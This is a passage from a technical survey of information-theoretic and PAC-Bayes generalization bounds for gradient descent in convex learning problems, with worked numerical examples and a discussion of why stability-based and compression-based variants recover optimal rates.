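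With n = 10 there are 200 coordinates, and ten of the weights are 0.316. The loss on every training example is −0.316. A new example lands on one of those ten coordinates with probability 10/200, so the population risk is −0.05 × 0.316 = −0.016. The gap is

−0.016 − (−0.316) = 0.300.

Two training examples sometimes share a coordinate, which raises the average gap to 0.31. With n = 100, there are 20,000 coordinates, 100 weights of 0.1, and a gap of 0.0995. Gradient descent also learns well here, with an excess risk of about 0.055 for n = 10 and 0.007 for n = 100.

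Now take a supersample of n pairs, from each of which a coin picks one example for training. If all 2n examples have different coordinates, the weights give away every coin, because only the example used in training has a non-zero weight at its coordinate. The chance of this is a birthday problem. For n = 10 it is

(1 − 1/200)(1 − 2/200) … (1 − 19/200) = 0.374,

and as n grows it approaches 1/e, or 0.368. Counting only these supersamples, in which the weights carry n ln 2 nats about the coins, gives

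CMI ≥ 0.374 × 10 × ln 2 = 2.60 nats,

so the CMI bound is at least √(8 × 2.60/10) = 1.44.

| | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 200 | 20,000 |
| True gap | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chance of no repeated coordinate | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| CMI, nats, at least | 2.6 | 25.5 |
| CMI bound on the gap, at least | 1.44 | 1.43 |

With ten times as much data, the true generalization gap falls to a third, but the bound does not change. The bound is also vacuous, because adding it to the training loss gives an upper limit above 1, and no example can have a loss above 1.

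Haghifam and colleagues use only the fact that the probability of no repeats is at least 0.1, which gives a bound of at least 0.74. The actual bound is higher. The weights hide a given coin only if the unused example in that pair shares a coordinate with some training example, which happens with probability at most 1/(2n). Adding up the information about the n coins one at a time gives a CMI of at least (1 − 1/(2n))·n ln 2, so the bound is at least 2.30 for n = 10 and 2.35 for n = 100.

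Since that count treats each coin separately, individual-sample CMI fails as well. Evaluated CMI also fails, because the loss is zero on an unused example and negative on a used one. The ordinary mutual information bound gets worse with more data. A list of n coordinates out of 2n² carries about 38 nats for n = 10 and 627 for n = 100, so the bound rises from 2.8 to 3.5.

Those 38 and 627 nats are also the average KL divergence in a classical PAC-Bayes bound with the best prior, which is the average posterior. No other prior can make the divergence much smaller on typical samples. For n = 100, no list of training coordinates has a probability above e^(−626). A prior can assign probability e^(−600) or more to at most e^600 lists, so the chance that the divergence falls below 600 nats is at most e^(−26). A prior trained on half of the data has the same problem with the other half, because the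 coordinates in the first half carry no information about those in the second.

### A problem that noise cannot fix

Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights, as described earlier, solves the problem in the simple example. Very strong noise, projected back into the ball, turns the weights into a random point on its surface, which carries no information about the training data. The residual terms then total only about 1/√n, because gradient descent's losses were within about 1/√n of zero. For n = 100 the total is 0.10, the same as the true gap.

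To defeat the noise, Haghifam and colleagues needed a problem in which strong noise does real damage. They adapted one from Amir, Koren and Livni. Each example is a list of d fair random bits z(i), and the loss is

Σ z(i)w(i)² + λ Σ z(i)w(i) + max{0, the largest w(i)},

where λ is at most 1/(n√d). The first part penalizes large weights wherever the example has a one. The second gives the weights at those coordinates a slight push below zero. The third has a kink at zero, and it matters only while some weight is zero or above.

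A coordinate is *bad* if all n training examples have a zero there. Each coordinate is bad with probability 2^(−n), so the problem needs exponentially many coordinates to contain any bad ones. Haghifam and colleagues use d = 1.5n²·2ⁿ, which gives about 1.5n² bad coordinates. For n = 10, about 150 of the 153,600 coordinates are bad.

Gradient descent starts at the origin and takes 2n² steps of size η = 1/(n√(5n)), or 200 steps of size 0.014 for n = 10. It treats the bad coordinates differently from the others:

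1. The first step moves the good weights slightly below zero. The first two parts of the loss have no gradient at the bad coordinates, so the bad weights stay at zero.
2. The largest weight is now zero, and only the bad coordinates have it. The gradient of the third part picks out one of them, and the second step moves that weight to −η.
3. Each later step does the same to another bad weight, until all of them are at −η. Every weight is then negative and the third part is flat, so the bad weights stop moving.

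The result is a good predictor. For n = 10, the training risk is almost exactly zero. On a new example, about half of the 150 bad coordinates equal one, and each of these adds η² to the loss, so the population risk is about 75 × 0.0002 = 0.015. Both the gap and the excess risk fall as 0.15/n.

The bad weights also show which examples were used for training. A training example has zeros at all 150 bad coordinates. An unused example has a one at each with probability 1/2, so the chance that it has zeros at all of them is 2^(−150). Anyone who knows the supersample can therefore recover nearly every coin from these weights.

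The noise must be large enough to mask 150 weights of size 0.014, but it is added to all 153,600 coordinates. The table shows the effect for n = 10.

| Noise σ per coordinate | Size of a bad weight, in units of σ | Residual terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 47 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 14 | 0.16 |
| 0.002 | 7 | 0.63 |
| 0.005 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

At σ = 0.002 the noise vector has a length of about 0.8, close to the radius of the ball, and each of the two risks rises by about half of that length squared. Nearly all the coins in every row can still be inferred from the weights. At σ = 0.005 a single bad weight is hard to distinguish from noise, but 150 together are not. Stronger noise would eventually hide the coins, but the residual terms would stay at about 1.0. The best total at any noise level is therefore about 1.0, compared with a true gap of 0.015.

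The theorem extends the same argument to large n, with a threshold at σ = 0.1/√d. Below the threshold, CMI is of order n and the mutual information is of order n³, while above it the residual terms stay above a constant. In the proof, that constant is only about 0.0006 and is positive only for n above 800, but the table suggests that the real effect is much larger. The result holds even if whoever chooses σ knows the loss and the source distribution. According to Haghifam and colleagues, the construction also works with more training steps, in every setting where their upper bound gives gradient descent the optimal rate.

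### The same failure with high probability

A large average divergence might come from a few unlucky samples, in which case a PAC-Bayes bound could still be small for most of them. Haghifam and colleagues rule this out for two versions of the complexity term K in the second construction:

- In the classical bound, K is the KL divergence of the posterior Q from the average posterior Q̄.
- In the conditional bound of Grünwald and colleagues, K is the divergence of Q from the average posterior over all 2ⁿ ways of picking one example from each pair, averaged over the unused examples.

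Their theorem gives a constant ω below 1 such that, for all large n and every δ below 1 − ω, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ − ω over the sample. At every noise level, the larger of

√((K + ln(n/δ))/n) and the sum of the residual terms

is at least a constant. A PAC-Bayes bound on gradient descent through the Gaussian surrogate contains both quantities, so for some fixed fraction of samples it does not shrink as n grows.

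The proof guarantees a large divergence on only a small fraction of samples. With noise below the threshold and n at least 16, the classical divergence exceeds 0.6n³ − 0.5 bits on more than 10% of samples, and the conditional divergence exceeds 0.1n bits on at least a ninth. Another estimate in the paper implies that failure is typical, because it puts the average conditional divergence within 1.1 bits of its maximum, n bits. By Markov's inequality, the conditional divergence is then below half its maximum on at most 14% of samples when n = 16, and this limit shrinks as n grows.

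Haghifam and colleagues left open whether a prior other than the average posterior might do better with high probability. The counting argument from the simple example suggests that no prior does for any fixed noise level below the threshold. A typical sample has at least n² bad coordinates, and any given set of that size has probability at most 2^(−n³). A prior that does not depend on the sample can favour only a negligible share of these sets, so the divergence is of order n³ for nearly all samples.

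The theorem for noisy weights covers only the final weights of full-batch gradient descent, with noise that is equally strong in every direction and a loss with a kink. When the paper appeared, it was not known whether the bounds with noise also fail for smooth or strongly convex losses, although the simple example shows that the bounds without noise fail even for a linear loss. (A *strongly convex* loss curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola.) Haghifam and colleagues also asked how many dimensions a counterexample needs. Their counterexamples use 2n² dimensions without noise and exponentially many with noise, or about 630 million for n = 20.

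### Could another algorithm reveal less?

Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, shows that any algorithm that reaches the same error rate as gradient descent must reveal a lot about its training data, as measured by ordinary mutual information. Replacing gradient descent with another algorithm therefore would not avoid the problem.

His example is a very easy learning problem. Each example z has d coordinates, each equal to either 1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss is the squared distance ‖w − z‖². The best weights are the mean of the source distribution, and the excess risk is the squared distance from that mean. Setting w to the average of n examples gives an expected excess risk of at most 1/n.

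Uniform convergence works well here, although it fails in Feldman's problem. The loss equals ‖w‖² − 2⟨w, z⟩ + 1, and only the middle term depends on the data, so for any weights in the unit ball, the gap is at most twice the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. In any dimension, that is at most 2/√n on average, or 0.02 with 10,000 examples.

Yet every algorithm that guarantees an average excess risk of ε, for ε below 1/54, must carry a lot of information for at least one source distribution. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

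I(W;S) ≥ d/(ε⁵n⁶).

At the optimal general rate, where ε is about 1/√n, the right side is d/n^(7/2). For a fixed sample size it grows in proportion to the dimension, while the true gap does not grow at all. The mutual information bound becomes vacuous once d exceeds roughly n^(9/2). (The constant in the proof is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, so the theorem shows how the bound depends on the dimension but does not give usable numbers.)

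The proof relies on a *fingerprinting lemma*, a tool from research on privacy attacks. Suppose the mean of each coordinate is chosen at random and hidden from the algorithm. The algorithm can estimate that mean well only if its weight in that coordinate is correlated with the training examples' values there. Livni proves that two suitably scaled variables with correlation β have mutual information of at least β⁴/8 nats. This amount is tiny for one coordinate, but it adds up over d coordinates. Adding noise doesn't get around the theorem, because noise strong enough to break the correlation also ruins the estimate.

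For every prior, the average complexity in classical PAC-Bayes bounds is at least the mutual information, so it also grows with the dimension.

Livni shows that rounding the weights to a grid limits the information to about d ln n nats. The difficulty here therefore differs from the one with threshold classifiers, where the information could be large because a single number needed very high precision. Substituting d ln n into the mutual information bound gives a rate of √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, which is no better than uniform convergence over all Lipschitz losses.

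### The trade-off between accuracy and CMI

A single example in Livni's problem can contain d bits, so memorizing just one would be enough to make the mutual information large. A large mutual information therefore does not show how many examples an algorithm remembers. By contrast, each example adds at most ln 2 nats to the CMI. Livni therefore asked whether some algorithm could achieve the optimal rate with a CMI well below √n.

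Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that none can. They constructed a convex, 1-Lipschitz problem in which every algorithm that achieves an excess risk of ε with high probability has, for some source distribution,

CMI ≥ constant/ε².

The number of dimensions must be at least of order n² ln n. At the optimal rate, ε is about 1/√n, so CMI is a constant fraction of n and the bound does not shrink as n grows.

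Extra data doesn't lower this minimum, but an algorithm can come close to it by training on about 1/ε² randomly chosen examples and ignoring the rest. The table shows the resulting trade-off for 10,000 examples, with constants ignored. The last column is 1/(ε√n), the smallest value the CMI bound can take for a learner with that excess risk.

| Excess risk ε | Minimum CMI, 1/ε² | Smallest possible CMI bound |
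|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 1,100 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 |

More accurate learners get worse guarantees. The risks in the two columns are equal at ε = n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 here. An algorithm can reach that risk by training on only 100 of the 10,000 examples, a kind of subsampling that Livni had called naive when asking for something better. The lower bound on CMI implies that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the standard CMI bound can't guarantee a risk below n^(−1/4) for all source distributions.

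The number 1/ε² comes from geometry. The hard problem uses the loss −⟨w, z⟩ again, now with examples whose coordinates are ±1/√d and slightly biased, so that their mean has a length of order ε. Accurate weights must point roughly in the direction of the mean. A fingerprinting argument then shows that the weights' inner products with the centred training examples (each example minus the mean) add up to at least order 1/ε. In high dimensions the centred examples are almost perpendicular, so weights of length 1 can have a total inner product of at most about √k with any k of them, and reaching 1/ε takes about 1/ε² examples.

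The constants in the paper's lemma again weaken the result, so at ε = 0.01 this argument guarantees about 17 examples instead of 10,000.

Restricting the problem to strongly convex losses doesn't help. An algorithm can then reach excess risk ε with only about 1/ε examples, but Attias and colleagues prove that its CMI must also be of order 1/ε. The same limits hold for individual-sample CMI. The argument that worked for support vector machines, whose output depends on only a few training examples, also fails in these convex problems, because any algorithm that learns from the optimal number of examples and builds its output from a subset of them needs a constant fraction of the sample.

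### Identifying individual examples

Even a large CMI could be spread across so many examples that nobody could say with confidence whether a particular one was in the training set. Attias and colleagues tested this with a game. An adversary who knows the source distribution receives the trained weights and one example, and must decide whether the example is from the training set or fresh. The adversary plays once for each training example and may only rarely label a fresh example as a training example.

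In their convex problem, an efficient adversary can correctly identify on the order of 1/ε² training examples, up to logarithmic factors, with at least constant probability. This applies to every learner that uses close to the optimal number of examples. They conclude that such learners must memorize a constant fraction of their data.

In *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025) found the error level at which this begins. They call an algorithm *traceable* if a test of its output can identify many of its training examples while rarely flagging fresh ones. They compare traceability with differential privacy.

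With ordinary Euclidean distance, the best excess risk of a differentially private algorithm is about √d/n when d exceeds n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Above that threshold, some accurate algorithms have no reliably traceable examples. Slightly below it, for some problem, every algorithm with excess risk α has about 1/α² traceable examples, which is about as many as it needs to reach that risk. With 10,000 examples and a million dimensions, the threshold is about 0.1, while the optimal rate is 0.01. An algorithm with an excess risk of 0.03 on that problem then has about 1,100 traceable examples.

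The result also shows that, at the optimal rate, memorization is unavoidable once d exceeds n by a logarithmic factor, whereas Attias and colleagues needed d of order n² ln n. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, that means a few hundred thousand dimensions rather than about a billion. Since identifying an example reveals the coin flip that selected it, the standard CMI bound also fails in these lower-dimensional problems.

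Voitovych and colleagues prove similar results when other ℓp norms measure the size of the weights and the steepness of the loss. The ℓp norm of the weights is the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values raised to the power p, so p = 2 gives ordinary length. The same threshold holds for p between 1 and 2. At p = 1, where learning takes about ln(d)/α² examples, an algorithm must be slightly more accurate before a constant fraction of those examples becomes traceable. For p above 2, tracing begins at an excess risk of about (d/n²)^(1/p), and about 1/α^p examples are traceable. The best error rate a private algorithm can achieve for p above 2 is still unknown, but it cannot be lower than this threshold.

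In classification, by contrast, a test can trace at most about v·ln²n of the n examples when the class has VC dimension v, and this fraction goes to zero as n grows. The limit also applies to thresholds, which no differentially private algorithm can learn when the inputs can be any real number.

*An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) studies the trade-off for a narrower measure of information, which uses only the difference between the two losses in each pair. For gradient descent, the simple example with 2n² coordinates already makes this measure large. The loss is −1/√n on the training example and usually zero on the unused one, so the sign of the difference reveals the coin flip that chose between them. In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) dispute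 the conclusion that memorization is necessary. They argue that a compressed version of any learner can have a similar generalization gap without memorizing its data.

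## Can modified bounds recover the optimal rate?

Several modified bounds shrink as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, on convex problems where the standard bounds stay above a positive constant. This rate comes from uniform stability or another classical argument, and the information term contributes little or nothing to it.

A standard bound multiplies the range of the loss by the square root of the information per example. In high dimensions, accurate learners can't keep that information small. A modified bound must therefore either replace the range of the loss with a smaller factor or measure the information in something other than the final weights.

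### Randomness in the order of the examples

London (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, treats SGD as a deterministic function of the sample and a list of T indices, which specifies the example used at each step. The prior and the posterior are distributions over such lists. The prior is uniform, so every example has probability 1/n of being picked at each step. If SGD also samples uniformly, the posterior equals the prior and the KL divergence is zero, however much information the final weights contain about the sample.

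To control the exponential moment, London needs the loss to be insensitive to both inputs. Suppose that replacing one training example changes the loss by at most β, that changing one index in the list changes it by at most β′, and that the loss lies between 0 and M. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors at once, the average gap over lists drawn from Q is at most

β + √(2[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ)] · [(M + 2nβ)²/n + 4Tβ′²]).

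The last bracket adds up squared changes in the gap. Replacing one of the n examples can change the gap by up to M/n + 2β, and changing one of the T indices can change it by up to 2β′.

The bound is useful only if β is of order 1/n. London proves that β is of this order for smooth, strongly convex objectives, with step sizes that shrink roughly as 1/t at step t. If the loss is L-Lipschitz and the curvature is at least γ, then β ≤ 2L²/(γn) and β′ ≤ 2L²/(γT). With M = L = γ = 1, 60,000 examples, 60,000 steps and 95% confidence, uniform sampling gives a bound of 7.1% on the gap. The bound would be 0.5% for a predictor fixed in advance.

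The best excess risk in strongly convex problems falls as 1/n, whereas this bound falls as 1/√n. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because no high-probability bound on the gap can shrink faster than 1/√n. The term β outside the square root falls as 1/n and is only 0.003% here. This term is the classical stability bound on the average gap, so the part of the bound with the optimal rate does not come from PAC-Bayes theory.

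London acknowledges that an earlier stability theorem by Elisseeff and colleagues gives the same result, up to a constant, for uniform sampling. The KL term is needed only when the sampling depends on the data. London's adaptive version of SGD draws an example more often if the model still gets it wrong. The KL divergence is then at most α/(1 − τ) times the expected number of errors on the examples drawn, where α sets how strongly an error raises an example's weight and τ sets how slowly the effect fades. With α = 0.01, τ = 0.5 and errors on 5% of 60,000 draws, the divergence could reach 60 nats, which would raise the bound from 7.1% to 29.5%.

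In London's experiments on CIFAR-10, adaptive sampling lowered the training error faster than uniform sampling. Larger values of α lowered it faster still but reduced the test accuracy. The experiments used a convolutional network, which does not meet the convexity assumption.

The theorem does not help with general convex Lipschitz losses, because the stability of gradient descent is then of order 1/√n instead of 1/n, and (M + 2nβ)²/n does not shrink as n grows. With 10,000 examples and the earlier stability limit of 0.08 for full-batch gradient descent, the bound exceeds 40. Feldman and Vondrák's later high-probability theorem avoids this problem, but it is a pure stability result with no prior or posterior.

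### Comparing a predictor with its neighbour

In the standard proofs, the range of the loss enters through the exponential moment. For an L-Lipschitz loss on a ball of radius R, this range contributes a factor of order LR, whatever the sample size. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, apply the change of measure to a smaller quantity, the difference between the losses of two weight vectors on a training example Z_i, where one vector comes from training with Z_i and the other from training with a fresh example in its place.

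As in the stability proof for gradient descent, the average of this difference is exactly the average gap. If the algorithm has uniform stability β, the difference is never more than β. The new bound therefore has β where the old one had LR:

average gap ≤ (√2·β/n) · Σ √I(W; Z_i).

The information I(W; Z_i) between the weights and one example can still be large or infinite. Another version of the bound avoids this by using a different information term. A fair coin picks one of the two swapped examples, and the term measures how much that example and both weight vectors reveal about which vector was trained on it. There are only two possible answers, so the term is at most ln 2 nats and the bound is at most √(2 ln 2)·β, or about 1.18β.

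Gradient descent with suitable steps has β of order 1/√n on convex Lipschitz losses, so the new bound reaches the optimal rate on both counterexamples of Haghifam and colleagues. In the simpler one, the observer can read the coordinates of the training examples from the final weights, and so nearly always answers correctly. The information therefore stays close to ln 2 however large the sample is, and the bound shrinks only because β does. Stability alone limits the average gap to β, so including the information makes the bound about 18% larger. Including it would help only if the observer gained less than half a nat.

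The coin-tossing problem is the opposite case. Its algorithm returns R or −R, and changing a single toss can flip the output, so β is 2LR and stability gives no useful bound. But the output carries at most ln 2 nats of information about the whole sample, so the combined bound is about 2.4LR/√n. The ordinary mutual information bound is tighter, at 1.18LR/√n. A single theorem now covers both problems, but in each one an older bound is tighter.

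Wang and Mao also bound the average squared gap, for losses between 0 and 1 and algorithms that ignore the order of the examples. Since the information can't exceed n ln 2 nats, their bound is at most about 8.2β² + 1/n. With 10,000 examples and β = 0.01, the root-mean-square gap is then at most about 3%. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound of 13.5% at 95% confidence and 30% at 99%. This bound has the right rate in n, but it grows as 1/√δ instead of √(ln(1/δ)). Wang and Mao leave better high-probability versions to future work.

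### Compressing the weights to one number

Sefidgaran and colleagues measure the information in a heavily compressed surrogate. Their main case is the linear loss −L⟨w, z⟩ of Attias and colleagues, with weights in a ball of radius R and examples of length at most 1. For L = R = 1, the proof has four steps:

1. Draw a random vector θ with independent standard normal coordinates, and reduce the weights w to the single number ⟨θ, w⟩. If this number is outside the range from −1 to 1, replace it with 0.
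2. Add noise that is uniform between −0.4 and 0.4. The result, u, lies between −1.4 and 1.4, so it carries at most ln(1.4/0.4) = 1.25 nats about the supersample's coins, in any dimension and for any sample size.
3. Use uθ as the surrogate weight vector. The conditional mutual information (CMI) bound on its average gap is 4.43/√n.
4. Bound the difference between the surrogate's average gap and that of w. If z̄ is the true mean of the examples minus their sample mean, the gap of w is −⟨w, z̄⟩. Over draws of θ, the product ⟨θ, w⟩⟨θ, z̄⟩ averages to ⟨w, z̄⟩, so the two average gaps would be equal if step 1 did not replace large numbers with 0. That replacement adds at most 2.63/√n.

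The total is 7.06/√n, rounded up to 8LR/√n for general L and R. With 10,000 examples and L = R = 1, that is 0.08, whereas the standard CMI bound stays at a constant. Each surrogate is a poor predictor because θ points in a random direction. Only its average gap is close to that of w, and the proof of this relies on the loss being linear.

The theorem holds for every algorithm that keeps its weights in the ball, so it can't depend on any property specific to gradient descent. Ordinary uniform convergence gives a tighter result, as it did in Livni's problem. The length of z̄ is at most 1/√n on average, so the average gap of any algorithm is at most LR/√n, an eighth of the projection bound. Step 4 of the projection proof also uses a bound on the length of z̄.

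The same bound covers Livni's squared-distance problem and the strongly convex problem of Attias and colleagues, because terms that depend only on the weights or only on the examples cancel out of the average gap. In the strongly convex problem, it does not achieve the best rate. With all constants equal to 1, minimizing the empirical risk has an average gap of at most 1/n, or 0.0001 with 10,000 examples, while the projection bound is 0.08. Random fluctuations partly explained the slower rate of London's bound, but they don't explain it here because the projection bound is on an average.

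Sefidgaran and colleagues extend the method to losses of the form g(⟨w, φ(z)⟩, z) + r(w). Here φ turns an example into a vector of bounded length, g is Lipschitz in its first argument, and r can be any function of the weights. Neither g nor r has to be convex. A single random direction is no longer enough, because the errors in the projected inner products don't average out. Projecting to d dimensions leaves an error of order 1/√d, while the CMI grows in proportion to d. The bound is thus of order

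√(d/n) + 1/√d,

which is smallest when d is about √n and then shrinks as n^(−1/4). With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, d is 100 and the bound is 0.1, compared with 0.01 at a rate of 1/√n. They expect that a finer analysis could reach 1/√n, and note that Rademacher complexity seems to give that rate already.

The convex problem that Haghifam and colleagues built to make Gaussian noise fail is outside this class because its loss contains a sum of squared weights selected by the example, which isn't a function of one inner product. However, according to Sefidgaran and colleagues, earlier work by Sefidgaran and Zaidi obtained a 1/n rate for a counterexample from Haghifam and colleagues' paper, using a mutual information bound on a compressed surrogate.

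### Does accurate learning require memorization?

Sefidgaran and colleagues dispute the conclusion of Attias and colleagues that accurate learners must memorize a constant fraction of their data. For any r > 0, they project the weights of any algorithm to about 500r·ln n dimensions, add noise, and map the result back to the original space. On average over the projection, this changes the generalization gap by at most a constant times n^(−r).

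The CMI of the compressed weights grows only as ln n. When the CMI is a vanishing fraction of n, as it is here, provably no adversary can reliably trace the data. An adversary that identifies a constant fraction of the training examples with probability q must also wrongly flag at least one fresh example with probability at least q. It could do equally well by guessing without looking at the examples.

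This protection requires large samples. With r = 1/2 and 10,000 examples, the compressed weights have about 2,300 coordinates, and their CMI could reach 3,000 nats out of a possible 6,900. With a million examples, it could reach only about 4,600 out of 693,000.

The two results are compatible because the compressed weights lie far outside the permitted ball. Their squared length is roughly the original number of dimensions divided by the compressed number. For 10,000 examples, Attias and colleagues require roughly a billion dimensions, which makes the compressed weights several hundred times as long as the ball's radius. Attias and colleagues' proofs require the weights to stay in the ball, and Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate violates this condition. The condition matters because, with a linear loss, a longer weight vector can have a lower loss than any vector in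 the ball.

A similar gap is also a weak requirement, since an algorithm that ignores its data has an average gap of zero and memorizes nothing. Another of their theorems keeps the population risk close as well, but the projection must then suit the source distribution, which a learner doesn't know. So a surrogate that does not memorize can account for a learner's small gap, but accurate learners in this problem must still memorize if they have to return weights inside the ball.

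### A surrogate that depends on everything

Earlier bounds for SGD use an auxiliary path that adds independent Gaussian noise to the real training path. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lets the auxiliary path shift at each step. It calls the result an "omniscient trajectory" because the shift may depend on the sample, the initial weights, the order of the examples and the entire training path.

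Let g_t be the change that SGD makes to the weights at step t, Δ_t the shift and σ_t the noise level. For a loss between 0 and 1, their first theorem limits the average gap to

√((1/(4n)) Σ E‖g_t − E[g_t] − Δ_t‖²/σ_t²) + shift penalty + flatness term.

The square-root term bounds the information in the auxiliary weights. The shift penalty is the average change in empirical risk caused by the total shift, minus the average change in population risk. The flatness term is the same difference for changes caused by the noise. With no shift, the formula reduces to a version of Wang and Mao's 2021 bound.

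Setting Δ_t = g_t − E[g_t] would also cancel all the variation between samples. The square root would then be zero, but the auxiliary path would no longer depend on the sample, so the shift penalty would equal SGD's entire generalization gap. A useful shift has to remove most of the information while leaving a penalty that can be bounded in some other way.

For gradient descent on convex L-Lipschitz losses, Peng and colleagues find such a shift by treating the examples one at a time. For example i, they replace the final weights W with E[W | all other examples], the average over every value that example i could have taken. This average carries no further information about example i once the others are known. Only the penalty remains, and the Lipschitz condition limits it:

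average gap ≤ (2L/n) · Σ E‖W − E[W | all other examples]‖.

The distance in this formula measures stability, or how much one example moves the weights. Bassily and colleagues bounded this distance for T steps of size η, which implies an average gap of at most 8L²√T·η + 8L²Tη/n. With L = 1, T = n² and η = n^(−3/2), the gap is at most 16/√n, or 0.16 for 10,000 examples. This is the optimal rate, with twice the constant of the original stability proof.

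Peng and colleagues see this as a way around the trade-off between accuracy and information, because gradient descent stays close to surrogates that memorize little. Nobody could run these surrogates as learning algorithms, because averaging over the missing example requires knowing the source distribution. They also sketch an extension, which they call partial and preliminary, to other accurate learners, provided the optimization error vanishes as the sample grows.

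### The ResNet-18 experiments

Peng and colleagues tested their bound on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained six networks at each setting, using different random splits of the training data, and measured the generalization gap in a capped cross-entropy loss. As they reduced the batch size, the gap fell, but Wang and Mao's 2021 bound rose with the gradient variance.

The new bound chooses the shift from the curvature of the loss. Moving the auxiliary weights along flat directions adds little to the bound, so it is small if networks trained on different samples differ mainly along those directions. In experiments, the bound followed the true generalization gap as the batch size, learning rate, amount of data, label noise, width, depth and weight decay varied, and it was only a few percent above the gap.

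This close match is less informative than it looks. A parameter λ controls how strongly the shift suppresses the information term, and the experiments that varied batch size and learning rate used λ = 10⁹. At that value, the shift moves the auxiliary weights almost exactly to the initial weights plus the average displacement over all training runs. That point doesn't depend on the sample, so the shift penalty nearly equals the whole gap.

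The experiment therefore mostly tests whether a second-order approximation, with gradients from held-out data, can reproduce the gap. Peng and colleagues report that the information and flatness terms almost vanish and that the penalty makes up most of the bound. They name its reliance on population gradients as the main limitation. The held-out data used to estimate those gradients could also be used to measure the gap directly.

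### Where the rate comes from

The table compares bounds on the average generalization gap for the simple counterexample of Haghifam and colleagues, which has 2n² coordinates. In this counterexample, replacing one training example moves the final weights of gradient descent by at most √2/√n, which gives a stability bound.

| Bound | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Standard CMI, at least | 2.35 | 2.35 |
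| CMI combined with stability, at most | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Shifted surrogate, at most | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| Projection to one dimension | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Stability alone, at most | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Average distance from sample mean to true mean, at most | 0.10 | 0.01 |

All the modified bounds shrink at the optimal rate. For the combined bound and the shifted surrogate, this rate comes from stability, and for the projection bound it comes from the convergence of the sample mean. The bounds in the last two rows come from classical arguments without information terms, and they are tighter than every modified bound.

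The change of measure works for any function of the predictor and the sample, so it is not why the standard bounds fail. A proof can use a stability estimate in this step and recover the optimal rate. But the explanation for why gradient descent generalizes in these problems then comes from the stability proof, which uses convexity and small step sizes.

None of these bounds can recover the optimal rate of one-pass SGD in the problem of Koren and colleagues, because the size of the gap doesn't shrink there.

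### Outside convex problems

Stability is harder to obtain for neural networks. When the loss is smooth but not convex, a gradient step of size η can multiply the distance between two weight vectors by 1 + sη, where s measures how quickly the gradient changes. With s = 10 and a constant step size of 0.01, 1,000 steps could multiply the distance by about 10⁴¹. If the step size shrinks as 0.01/t, where t is the step number, the factor is only 2.1.

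Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, note that practitioners rarely use steps that shrink as 1/t because they make training too slow. They prove stability with steps of order 1/√t for some networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c³. Only the direction of the weight vector affects such a network's classifications. If the vector shrinks, a step of order 1/√t can change its direction by only about as much as a step of order 1/t would at a fixed length.

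The result requires noisy labels and a special loss, computed after rescaling the weights to length 1. It also assumes that the training loss never falls below half of the lowest possible population loss, which excludes networks that fit the noisy labels perfectly.

*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves optimal rates for networks without using PAC-Bayes bounds. It studies regression with squared error and smooth activation functions, and shows that a very wide network trained by gradient descent or SGD makes nearly the same predictions as a *kernel method*, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. Kernel methods have known optimal rates, and the network achieves the same rates up to logarithmic factors.

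If the kernel can represent the target function, the bound on excess risk falls as 1/√n, or faster under stronger assumptions. For gradient descent, the 1/√n guarantee requires a width of order n^(5/2). With 10,000 examples, that is 10 billion units in each hidden layer, ignoring constants that grow with the depth and the input dimension.
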